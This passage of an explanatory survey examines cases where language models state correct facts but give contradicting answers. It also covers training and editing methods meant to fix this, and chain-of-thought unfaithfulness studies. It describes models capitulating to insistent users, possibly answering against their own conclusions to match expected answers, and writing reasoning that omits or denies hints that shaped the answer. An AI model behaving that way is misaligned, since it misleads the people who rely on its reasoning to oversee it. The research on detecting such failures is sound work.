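
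and presses the button with the highest one. Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed. For an untried button it is infinite, so the method tries every button once before it repeats any.

Schmied and colleagues counted the model's reasoning as correct if the model gave the right button the highest score. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time (89% in an appendix), yet only 21% of the model's actions were optimal and 58% were greedy, meaning that the model chose the best button it had already tried when a different button had the highest score. The paper presents the 21% and 58% as shares of the cases with correct reasoning, but its introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. The two greedy figures nearly agree if 58% is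 a share of all actions, because it would then be about two-thirds of the actions that followed correct reasoning.

In the paper's example, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It scored blue at 1.17 and green at 1.47, and correctly wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores, adding that it would explore them later. It then stated that green had the highest score and pressed green. It also miscalculated blue's score, which should have been about 1.6, but the test only required the right button to have the highest score.

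So in this example, the model wrote down scores that imply the right conclusion but never reached that conclusion. It drew the wrong one and acted on it. The scoring program compared the scores itself, supplying the step that the model had got wrong. The example is therefore a failure to draw the right conclusion from stated facts, like a failure to compare two birth dates.

The definitions also imply that every greedy action happened while at least one button was still untried. Once the player has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, and the researchers count pressing it as optimal rather than greedy. The model may have had trouble treating infinity as a score to compare with 1.47, or it may have been biased toward buttons with a known reward.

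When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the UCB method. With no untried buttons left, it chose well from the information it had. We can't tell from this result whether it was using UCB scores by then, since picking the button with the best average would often work about as well.

Training the models on rewards from the game made them explore more. The share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12% in games with ten buttons. Schmied and colleagues describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the two smaller ones, so the increase in exploration is only indirect evidence that the trained models acted on their own reasoning more often.

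### Right answers lost during reasoning

A model may also favour the right answer partway through its reasoning and then move away from it. This might help explain why more reasoning sometimes makes results worse. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved fewer SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below it.

*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a version of the early answering test to look for such cases in Gemma 4 12B. The model gave the right answer at some earlier point but finished with a wrong one on 179 of 1,198 difficult multiple-choice questions (14.9%). The rate was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 28.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

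Many of these may be lucky guesses. A model that can't work out the answer may switch between options several times and pick the right one along the way. The difference between the two datasets fits this, because a lucky guess is more likely on GPQA, where questions have four options, than on MMLU-Pro, where most have ten. But GPQA questions are also harder for the model, which could raise the rate for other reasons.

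To reduce the effect of guessing, the researchers ran the same questions again from the beginning. On questions where the model had first reached the right answer and then lost it, it did so again 46.8% of the time, far more often than on questions it had originally got right or had got wrong throughout. In about a quarter of the cases, it gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it, which would be roughly 4% of all the questions in the original set.

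High confidence makes a random guess less likely but doesn't rule one out, since a model can be very confident in an answer it has little reason to believe. It would help to measure how often the model drops a wrong option after holding it with over 90% confidence. If it does this as often as it drops the right one, it may simply be changing its mind a lot on hard questions. A commenter suggested another check: keep the reasoning up to the point where the model had the right answer, then let it continue many times from there. The reply was that a lucky guess would also disappear in most of these continuations. That is true of weak guesses, but the check would be more informative if it used only cases with confidence above 90%.

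The researchers also trained linear probes to recognise when the model was about to lose a right answer, so that they could stop its reasoning in time. Even on the questions where the model had lost the right answer, stopping early raised accuracy by at most 5.2%. The model was about to lose the right answer in only 8% of the training examples, and in most of those it had little confidence in that answer, so the probes had few clear cases to learn from.

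In these losses, unlike in Claude's logic errors, the right answer appeared because the researchers interrupted the model and made it choose. The model may never have written that answer in its reasoning, and its final answer may follow from what it wrote later. A lost answer is a fact-answer mismatch only if the reasoning states a fact that supports the right answer. When it does, later reasoning may have outweighed that fact. Measuring the answer margin just after the model states the fact, and again at the end of the reasoning, would show whether this had happened.

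### Could a model give a wrong answer on purpose?

In the cases so far, the model answered wrongly because it made some kind of error. A model could also reach the right conclusion but give a different answer because something in its situation favours that answer, such as a user who keeps insisting on it.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* tests reasoning models for this failure. A simulated user repeatedly objects to a model's correct answers on questions from three datasets, including MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper checks separately whether the reasoning still supports the right answer and whether the model still gives that answer, which a plain count of changed answers would not distinguish. If both change, the user has persuaded the model. If only the answer changes, the paper calls it *unfaithful capitulation*.

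The name suggests that the model knows the right answer and gives in. The results fit that reading, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the model just copies a wrong letter from the recent text. The errors were most common after the user had named such a letter. A tester could check for copying by putting the same letter into the conversation without any pressure, for instance as the label of an unrelated item. If the answer still changes, copying is the better explanation. If it changes only when the user insists, the pressure matters, though the model may still not have weighed its options and decided to please the user.

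Training can favour a wrong answer too, as it did in the geometry problem. A model that had worked out which answer its developers expected could deliberately give that answer after concluding that another was correct. The geometry transcript doesn't look like a deliberate choice, because the model kept trying to correct itself and the "say 48" feature was active before it had calculated anything. A deliberate choice would more plausibly depend on features related to the reward or to the developers' expectations, and switching those features off should restore the answer that the reasoning supports.

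## What makes a model use the facts it states?

Developers can change a model's training or prompt, or edit its activations while it runs. Which of these might help depends on why the stated fact had too little effect on the answer.

| Why the fact didn't lead to the right answer | What might help |
|---|---|
| The wrong answer was settled before the model wrote the fact | Training the answer to change when the reasoning changes, or answering in a new conversation |
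| A learned answer outweighed the fact | Training that gives the text more weight, or editing the activations |
| The model didn't draw the conclusion | Training the model to write the missing step, or prompting for it |
| The model reached the right conclusion and gave another answer | Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer, or a prompt that puts the answer after the steps |

Studies of these methods mostly report accuracy or a faithfulness score. They rarely count the cases where a model states a correct fact and still answers wrongly, so readers often have to infer how well a method would work on those cases.

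### Crystal: training the facts and the answer in turn

Crystal uses the same weights to write statements and to answer. Its training rewards a statement $k$ according to how much it improves the model's own answer:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh m(k) - \tanh m(\varnothing)\right].$$

The tanh function compresses each answer margin into the range from −1 to 1. A statement that turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one scores almost +1, and one that does the reverse scores almost −1. Because of this compression, a fact that is outweighed may score close to 0, as these invented margins show.

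| Margin without the statement | Margin with it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +3 | 0.995 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.76 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.12 |
| −8 | −4 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the statement halves the gap between the correct answer and a strongly favoured wrong one, but this barely raises the reward. Crystal therefore learns to write statements that fix wrong answers when it was already close to the right one.

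Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate statements written by GPT-3 and to answer with those statements in its input. In the second, the model writes its own statements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the writing to earn more reward. The model also learns from the correct answers how to answer with its own statements in its input. Both stages alternate between a block of updates for writing and a block for answering. Combining the two kinds of update throughout, instead of alternating, lowered the average accuracy of the smallest model (770 million parameters) from 66.7% to 66.3%.

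Liu and colleagues left out training on questions without statements because the model might learn from it to bypass its own statements. When they added such training to the first stage for the smallest model, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 65.4%. It is plausible that the model had learned to bypass its statements, but they didn't test whether its answers depended less on them.

Crystal was 1.5 to 2.5 points more accurate than models trained to answer the same datasets directly. On fifteen datasets that neither had trained on, the advantage was 2.0 to 4.3 points. Reinforcement learning added only 0.5 to 0.6 points on the training datasets, so most of the gain there was already present after the model had learned to imitate GPT-3. Combining predictions from several statements may also have helped, even if no single statement had much influence.

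The anemometer error came from a model that had gone through this training. One possible reason for the error is that the answering step always trains the model towards the correct answer, even when the statement is false or irrelevant and the model does best by disregarding it. The training penalises the model for disregarding a true statement only when this leads to a wrong answer.

### Training the answer to follow changed reasoning

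Paul and colleagues add such a penalty in a method called FRODO, which uses one model to write the reasoning and another to answer. GPT-3 supplies correct reasoning for each training question, along with irrelevant reasoning and *counterfactual* reasoning, which leads to a different answer. The writing model learns to prefer the correct version. The answering model has three objectives:

- **Correct answer.** After correct reasoning, it should give the correct answer.
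- **Counterfactual answer.** After counterfactual reasoning, it should give the answer that this reasoning supports, even though that answer is wrong.
- **Margin.** It should give the correct answer a clearly higher score after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning.

For the earlier question of whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, the counterfactual objective trains the model to answer "yes" if the reasoning describes both as gods of the sea. The same question then has different target answers depending on the reasoning, so the model can't succeed by looking at the question alone. The method therefore suits cases where the model ignores facts it has stated or settles on an answer in advance.

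The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of FRODO and ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning from GPT-3. QuaRel is a set of questions about how quantities such as speed and friction affect each other.

| Base model | Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770M) | Ordinary | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| T5-large (770M) | FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
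| T5-3B | Ordinary | 65.1 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| T5-3B | FRODO | 82.1 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 78.2 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 70.1 |
| Mistral 7B | FRODO | 81.9 | 78.2 | 84.9 | 72.3 |

FRODO was more accurate in every case. Paul and colleagues also used mediation analysis to measure the indirect effect, which is how many points of accuracy a model loses when the reasoning changes. For T5-3B, it rose from 32.2 to 39.9 on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel. Without the counterfactual objective, it reached only 34.6 on StrategyQA.

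But a more accurate model can show a larger indirect effect simply because it has more accuracy to lose. On StrategyQA, the indirect effect is about 49% of the model's accuracy in the table with either training method. On QuaRel, it is 35% with ordinary training and 33% with FRODO. The comparison is rough, because the accuracies were measured with the models' own reasoning and the indirect effects with GPT-4's. It still suggests FRODO may have improved the answers more than it strengthened their dependence on the reasoning.

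Paul and colleagues also noticed that the reasoning in the training data for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to copy it. A model can use its own text this way without learning to draw conclusions from it. Copying would not help with the anemometer statement, because that statement names two of the options.

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to newer models without manually checking the data. The method replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, then lets the model continue. It measures how much less likely the original answer has become and fine-tunes the model on continuations in which the replacement had a clear effect. The training skips the irrelevant fact itself, so the model doesn't learn to write such facts.

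Before training, replacing a step made Qwen3-8B's answer on StrategyQA about 1.1 times less likely on average. After training, it made the answer about 1.6 times less likely, and accuracy had risen from 87% to 91%. A typical step still had a modest effect, which isn't necessarily a fault, because other steps may support the same answer.

### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

The consistency rewards that Jia and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used on image-and-text models are better suited to models that reach the right conclusion and then give a different answer, a problem that none of the work above targets directly. Several other methods work similarly.

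*CLARity* (2025) uses a small language model to read the reasoning on a multiple-choice question and identify which options the reasoning supports. The model being trained loses reward if those options differ from its final answer, or if its reasoning never clearly assesses the options. This would penalise a model that concluded that B was right and then chose C.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) describes a training method that keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options, and has the model answer again. The reward depends on whether the two answers are correct and agree. A model that picked the same letter again out of habit would be choosing a different answer. The method raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics questions with images, compared with rewarding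 only the final answer. It also restored agreement between reasoning and answer.

The benefit of a consistency reward seems to depend on how much reasoning a task needs. *CORA* (2026) found that the reward improved training more on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, than on another dataset, SAT, and attributed the difference to the puzzles needing more intermediate reasoning.

A model can also earn these rewards by writing reasoning to justify an answer it was already likely to give. Rewarding correct answers discourages this only when that answer is wrong.

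### Changing the explanation instead of the answer

If a statement and an answer conflict, training can change either one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it *self-alignment* when training changes a model's behaviour to fit its description of that behaviour, and *self-description* when it changes the description to fit the behaviour. They propose training models for *self-consistency* in general, by scoring groups of outputs together instead of one at a time. In one version, a function $\phi$ gives 0 to a consistent group and −1 to an inconsistent one, and training maximises

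$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

Crystal could become consistent on the anemometer question by answering "wind speed" or "wind direction", or by writing that an anemometer measures air pressure. All three score equally on the consistency term, so the ordinary objective has to favour the true statement and the correct answer. Pres and colleagues similarly warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, and recommend combining consistency with the usual training. They also say consistency might make a model too rigid, and cite experiments in which consistency training increased a model's tendency to agree with users. Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test it on fact-answer mismatches.

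#### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model to state in its reasoning how a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion about the answer, influenced it. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included a cue. A second language model read the reasoning that the first model wrote with the cue present and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

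In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user added "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but presented "no" as its own moral judgement. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still answered "no".

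The training did not change the answer but made the text openly conflict with it. This could lead to more answers that go against the stated considerations, but they would be much easier to understand because the text would now include what outweighed those considerations. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before training and 87% after, with a false alarm rate below 3% after training.

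The method helped much less with cues that count *against* an option, such as a comment in the prompt marking it as incorrect. A combined score for detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, and from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option. Many supporting facts also rule something out, as the anemometer statement does for air pressure. But Hase and Potts trained on cues in the prompt, so it isn't certain that facts the model writes itself would cause the same difficulty.

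Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers during this training, and they expect that rewarding them would largely prevent the drop.

### Giving the facts to a second copy

Changing the prompt takes less compute than retraining. Rao and colleagues' look-up prompt removed Claude's errors on logic problems of the depth they tested, but someone had to design it for those problems. *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) tests a more general method called PREP. One copy of a model writes information relevant to the question. A second copy, in a new conversation, receives that information and the question as a message from the user.

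They compared PREP with several ways of using a single copy. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for Phi-3, Aya 23 and Command-R, which have 14 to 35 billion parameters. The shared materials test has 100 questions, such as whether a trash can or a war flag is less likely to contain a material found in dental braces. The other columns use 500 questions each.

| Arrangement | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
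|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 58.7 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 86.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 65.3 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 84.5 |
| One copy, a single request for facts and answer | 65.7 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| One copy, facts first and answer in the next turn | 59.7 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| One copy, with its facts pasted into the next user message | 64.0 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| Two copies (PREP) | 67.7 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 88.3 |

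On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, every arrangement in which a single copy of the model wrote facts did worse than answering directly. Passing the facts to a second copy did slightly better than answering directly, by 0.7 and 1.7 points respectively. Some of PREP's gain over step-by-step reasoning came from giving a definite answer more often. On StrategyQA, Phi-3 gave no definite answer to 21 questions with step-by-step reasoning, but to only 8 with PREP.

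Yu and colleagues conclude that models make better use of information that appears to come from the user. But a new conversation also removes any leaning towards an answer that the model developed while writing the facts, which could help with early commitment. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Pasting the facts into a user message in the same conversation keeps the earlier text and repeats the facts, and the repetition may harm performance. A better test would start a new conversation in both cases and change only whether the facts appeared as the user's words or the model's own.

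Yu and colleagues had first tried models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the shared materials questions. The models' results were not distinguishable from guessing with any of the prompting methods. They barely beat chance even when the researchers gave them the relevant materials, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. These questions require comparing lists of materials and then choosing the object that is *less* likely to match. The small models probably failed to draw that conclusion, and passing the facts to a second copy doesn't supply it.

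All of these models date from 2024 and none was trained to reason at length, so the results don't establish that PREP's advantage holds for current models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did benefit from being given its own recalled facts in a fresh prompt, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare this with leaving the same facts in the original conversation. Current models that recall facts at length by default may also gain less from a separate request for them.

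### Editing the model's activations

If a model contains information that its output doesn't reflect, changing its activations might correct the answer without retraining. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard needing urgent attention, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

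A linear probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written responses flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). Unlike Crystal, Qwen had not necessarily written down the relevant fact, so these cases concern information that can be read from a model's activations rather than facts it has stated.

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior, but this gap means little because it is the difference between an AUROC and a detection rate, which measure different things. The program that checked the responses also missed many warnings because it searched for keywords and the warnings were worded differently. With a better program, the same model's measured hazard detection rate was 72.9%.

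The mix of cases may also have made the probe's task easier. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real patient messages. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the doctor's half, so a probe that detected only which half a case came from would score about 83%. The actual probe scored considerably higher, but some of its success may have come from differences in writing style.

The researchers then tried four kinds of edit, the first on a different model, Steerling-8B, and the others on Qwen:

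- **Concepts.** Steerling-8B passes information through thousands of labelled medical concepts, which a researcher can turn up or down. The best setting for hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 that the model had detected. Changing random concepts had similar effects.
- **Features.** A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into simpler patterns, found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Strengthening the top 20 corrected nothing and lost nothing.
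- **Activation patching.** The researchers pushed the activations at one layer towards those typical of detected hazards. At normal strength this corrected 6 of 79 misses and lost 6 of 65 detections. At five times that strength it corrected 16 and lost 5.
- **Steering along a "truthfulness" direction.** This used a similar direction, taken from the layer where the probe worked best. At normal strength it corrected 5 and lost 5, and at ten times that strength it corrected 19 and lost 4.

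Even the best edit left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers derived the direction from the same detected and missed hazards they tested it on. These counts leave out the harmless cases, so an edit that only made the model report hazards more often would look like an improvement.

Surprisingly, the feature edits had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The edits may instead have been too weak or applied incorrectly, since even the random control changed nothing.

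They suggest either using the probe separately to refer doubtful cases to a person or changing the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) applied retraining to a related problem, science questions that contain an error. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the error 95.0% of the time when asked directly whether such a question was faulty, but only 10.8% of the time when asked simply to answer it.

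Ahn and colleagues trained the model on its own responses to both kinds of request and taught it to begin each response with a marker showing whether it would examine the question or answer it. After training, the model objected to 67.8% of the faulty questions without a hint, while its accuracy on two ordinary reasoning tests fell by about a point or less. The 95.0% may exaggerate how well the model could recognise faulty questions, because every question in that test was faulty and a model that always found fault would have scored 100%. But the training did get the model to apply in its ordinary answers a judgement it could make on request, which is roughly what the activation edits had failed to do.

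### When the stated facts are false

Training a model to follow the text it writes also makes it follow the mistakes in that text. FRODO's counterfactual objective explicitly trains the model to give a wrong answer after misleading reasoning.

*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) describes a training method that changes an operator in the model's reasoning, for example from minus to plus, and penalises the model if its answer stays the same. In one arithmetic problem, the change turned 20 − 8 into 20 + 8. Ordinary models still gave the original answer, 12, while the trained model answered 28.

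Akter and colleagues count this as proof that the answer depends on the reasoning, but the correct answer was still 12. Among the GSM8K problems that a model got right, such edits changed 22.4% of the answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1% after the new training. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the share rose from 25.1% to 84.6%. Accuracy on unedited reasoning fell by only about one point on each dataset, so a standard accuracy test would barely show how much more easily a false step could now mislead the model.

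Other methods have had larger drawbacks. In Swaroop and colleagues' results, Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, well outside the margins of error, although they report no significant change in accuracy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for faithfulness and correctness conflicted. When training combined them, the total reward rose but the correctness part stagnated.

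Training a model to rely more on the facts it states can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how often those facts are right. Suppose that in 1,000 questions, a model states a correct fact but answers wrongly 40 times, and answers correctly 60 times after stating something false that supports a wrong answer. If training makes it follow its stated facts in half of each group, it corrects 20 wrong answers and makes 30 right answers wrong. The second group may be large in practice, since Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered correctly in Gekhman and colleagues' tests despite stating a false fact. However, not every false fact would have supported a wrong answer.

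*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its reasoning from whether that reasoning constrains what it writes next, and tests the second by inserting errors into the reasoning. A developer could run the same test before and after training, and also count the mismatches between stated facts and answers that the training corrects. Improving the facts a model states can also improve its accuracy. In FRODO, removing the training that taught the writing model to prefer correct reasoning lowered average accuracy by about two points, even though the answering model still had all three of its objectives.

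## What do these failures show about stated reasoning as an explanation?

People read a model's reasoning partly to find out why it gave its answer. A fact-answer mismatch suggests that the reasoning has left something out. The argument for this has five steps:

1. If what the stated facts support had settled the answer, the answer would agree with them.
2. The answer goes against them.
3. So something other than what the facts support at least helped to settle the answer.
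4. The text does not mention that other influence.
5. So the text is not a complete account of why the model gave this answer.

The first step is about what the facts *support*, because a fact can also lead a model to an answer that the fact doesn't support. When InstructGPT compared George Atzerodt with Andrew Johnson, it may have taken the later birth year to mean the older person. The dates would then have determined its answer, but through a mistaken rule that the text never states. The other influence could instead be a memorised answer, a word association or chance.

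The fourth step doesn't always hold. In the bandit game, Gemma 2 wrote that green had the highest score, and that false statement may be a good explanation of why it pressed green. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave a reason for calling Tsutomu Seki a politician, which was that there might be another person of that name. Crystal and InstructGPT wrote nothing in favour of their wrong answers, so the argument holds for the anemometer and Atzerodt cases.

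Each failure supports a conclusion about only one answer. Even in that case, the stated fact may have had some influence but been outweighed. The failure also doesn't show that stated reasoning generally has no effect on answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* warns against treating reasoning as an explanation, but it allows that on difficult tasks the written steps may be part of the computation that produces the answer. It also cites contrary evidence, such as models that did about as well after training on corrupted reasoning as after training on correct reasoning, and suggests judging faithfulness task by task.

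The same paper adds two requirements to causal relevance and dependence. A faithful explanation should be *complete*, including every important cause of the answer (though not every internal computation), and *sound*, with steps that meet normal standards of reasoning. The paper treats soundness less strictly, because the model's actual reasoning may have been bad. When all five steps of the argument hold, the text is always incomplete. If the model ignored the fact, the text also fails the requirement of causal relevance.

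### Mismatches that readers can see and omissions that they can't

When the stated reasoning contradicts the answer, anyone who understands both can notice the contradiction. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without one, when it supports the answer but omits what produced it.

Turpin and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in 2023. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to justify it without ever mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

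Later studies put the answer into the prompt as a hint. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another study found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate depends heavily on the test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had influenced their answers.

#### Cases without planted hints

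Hints make the hidden influence easy to identify, but they make the situation artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, so exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes". Fifteen models answered each question ten times with step-by-step reasoning.

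One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. It usually also answered "no" to the second, this time incorrectly, writing that the two places were on different continents, so neither was south of the other in a meaningful sense.

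The second response is a fact-answer mismatch. It correctly places the salt flat in Argentina and the river in India, so anyone who knows where those countries are can see that the answer should be "yes". But the text also gives a reason for answering "no", so the fourth step of the argument seems to fail. Only the first response shows that something is missing, because the model compared the same two places in it without difficulty. A stated reason for going against a fact may therefore not be what produced the answer.

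Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model answered one correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, and if its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. With its reasoning feature on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two such pairs (0.04%).

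The lowest rates are hard to interpret. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs, or roughly 97, were still ambiguous after filtering, while DeepSeek-R1's rate amounts to only about 18 pairs. Claude's 0.04% rate is also partly due to caution, since at least one of its ten responses gave no definite answer on 27.1% of the questions. When the researchers let it reason for longer, it declined less often and its rate rose slightly.

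Changing the order of words in a question might also lead the model to recall different facts, even if it isn't trying to justify an answer it has already chosen. This could explain many of the pairs in which the model changed its facts, for instance by giving a film two different release dates. It can't explain the pairs in which the model kept the same facts and changed its argument, which made up 18% of unfaithful pairs in the median model. In a few pairs, the reasoning stayed the same but the model failed to reverse its yes or no, a visible mismatch that the researchers call "answer flipping".

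#### What it takes to detect each kind

The table sets the mismatch beside three other failures, all of which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-answer mismatch | Crystal writes that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, then answers "air pressure" | Compare the text with the answer |
| Silent correction | A model calculates a hypotenuse as 16, then uses the right value, 13, without comment | Compare the steps with one another |
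| Unmentioned cue | A model chooses B because the earlier right answers were all B | Change the cue and ask again |
| Unmentioned shortcut | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up approximate sums, but describes carrying digits | Examine the model's internal activity |

Changing the prompt and asking again can also reveal omissions that researchers did not introduce deliberately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used such experiments on a reasoning model and found cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

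Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is a good reason to check the answer, but agreement gives much less assurance, because the reasoning may omit something that caused the answer and readers can't tell this from the text. For the same reason, a low rate of mismatches doesn't show that a model's reasoning is trustworthy, especially if its training rewarded agreement.

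### Can reasoning be "faithful and correct" when the answer contradicts it?

Rao and colleagues describe the reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4's logic errors as "faithful and correct", although the steps led to "True" and the model answered "False". They present these errors as the converse of what Turpin and colleagues found, with the fault in the output and not in the explanation.

The steps were certainly correct, but whether they were faithful depends on what they are supposed to explain. If faithful reasoning has to produce the answer, steps that lead to "True" can't faithfully explain an answer of "False". Arcuschin and colleagues list a contradiction between the reasoning and the final answer among the usual signs of unfaithfulness.

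The label makes more sense if the steps describe how Claude arrived at "True" and leave its answer of "False" unexplained. But the results don't show that Claude wrote the steps before it answered. If it answered first, the steps explain nothing about that answer.

The label also fits if "faithful" means that each step follows from the operator's table in the prompt. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls this *context faithfulness*, which requires that the supplied material support or imply what the step states. The paper distinguishes it from *process faithfulness*, which is faithfulness in the usual sense. A step can have either property without the other. Claude's steps had context faithfulness, but Rao and colleagues' results don't establish that they had process faithfulness.

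### Right answers after unsupported steps

Pham and colleagues collected reasoning from ten models on questions that come with a passage or a set of documents. Human annotators judged whether each of 2,044 steps in 437 chains of thought was faithful to the supplied text. Among the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The share was 47.3% for logic questions from exams and 51.6% for questions that require combining facts from several documents.

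The researchers chose chains on which three language models had disagreed about the labels, so 49.5% is not an estimate for ordinary reasoning. An unfaithful step can also be true. Qwen3.5-27B was asked for the main airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. It wrote that the team was based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered "Stockholm Arlanda Airport". The annotators marked that step as unfaithful because the documents did not give Bromma's location.

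In another case, Qwen3-8B was asked to find the flaw in an argument that a man had committed fraud by selling a faulty bicycle. It first wrote that the sale met the definition of fraud. It then wrote that the definition requires the seller to know about the fault and that this seller did not, and it chose the right option.

In both cases the text includes what seems to have led to the answer, which was outside knowledge in the first and a correction in the second. The 49.5% therefore can't be the rate of hidden reasoning. An example from Arcuschin and colleagues is closer to hidden reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one combination for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. It correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works.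 But the text contains no such examination, so the answer must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a good guess.

In these cases, the reverse of a mismatch, a step is faulty or unsupported but the answer is right. Together, the two kinds of case show that the steps and the answer are poor checks on each other. They are much weaker evidence about whether the steps produced the answer. A model that depended entirely on its text could still make a mistake and correct it, as in the fraud question, and a model that ignored its text could write perfect steps and also answer correctly. Pham and colleagues mention that some chains with only faithful steps ended in wrong answers, which would be the closest cases to a mismatch, but they don't report how many.

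Unsupported steps still seem to do some harm. When Pham and colleagues rewarded the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only for its answers, its score on the logic questions rose from 50.7 to 53.5, while the share of faithful steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps brought the score to 56.0 and the share to 74.6%. The language models that measured faithfulness came from the same families as those that labelled the training data, so part of the rise in faithful steps may reflect biases they share. That doesn't affect the improvement in answers, which the researchers scored against the answer key.

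### Does the model know the fact it wrote?

When a model states a fact and then contradicts it in its answer, we can reasonably ask whether it knew the fact at all. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about people whose words and behaviour conflict, though mostly in terms of belief rather than knowledge.

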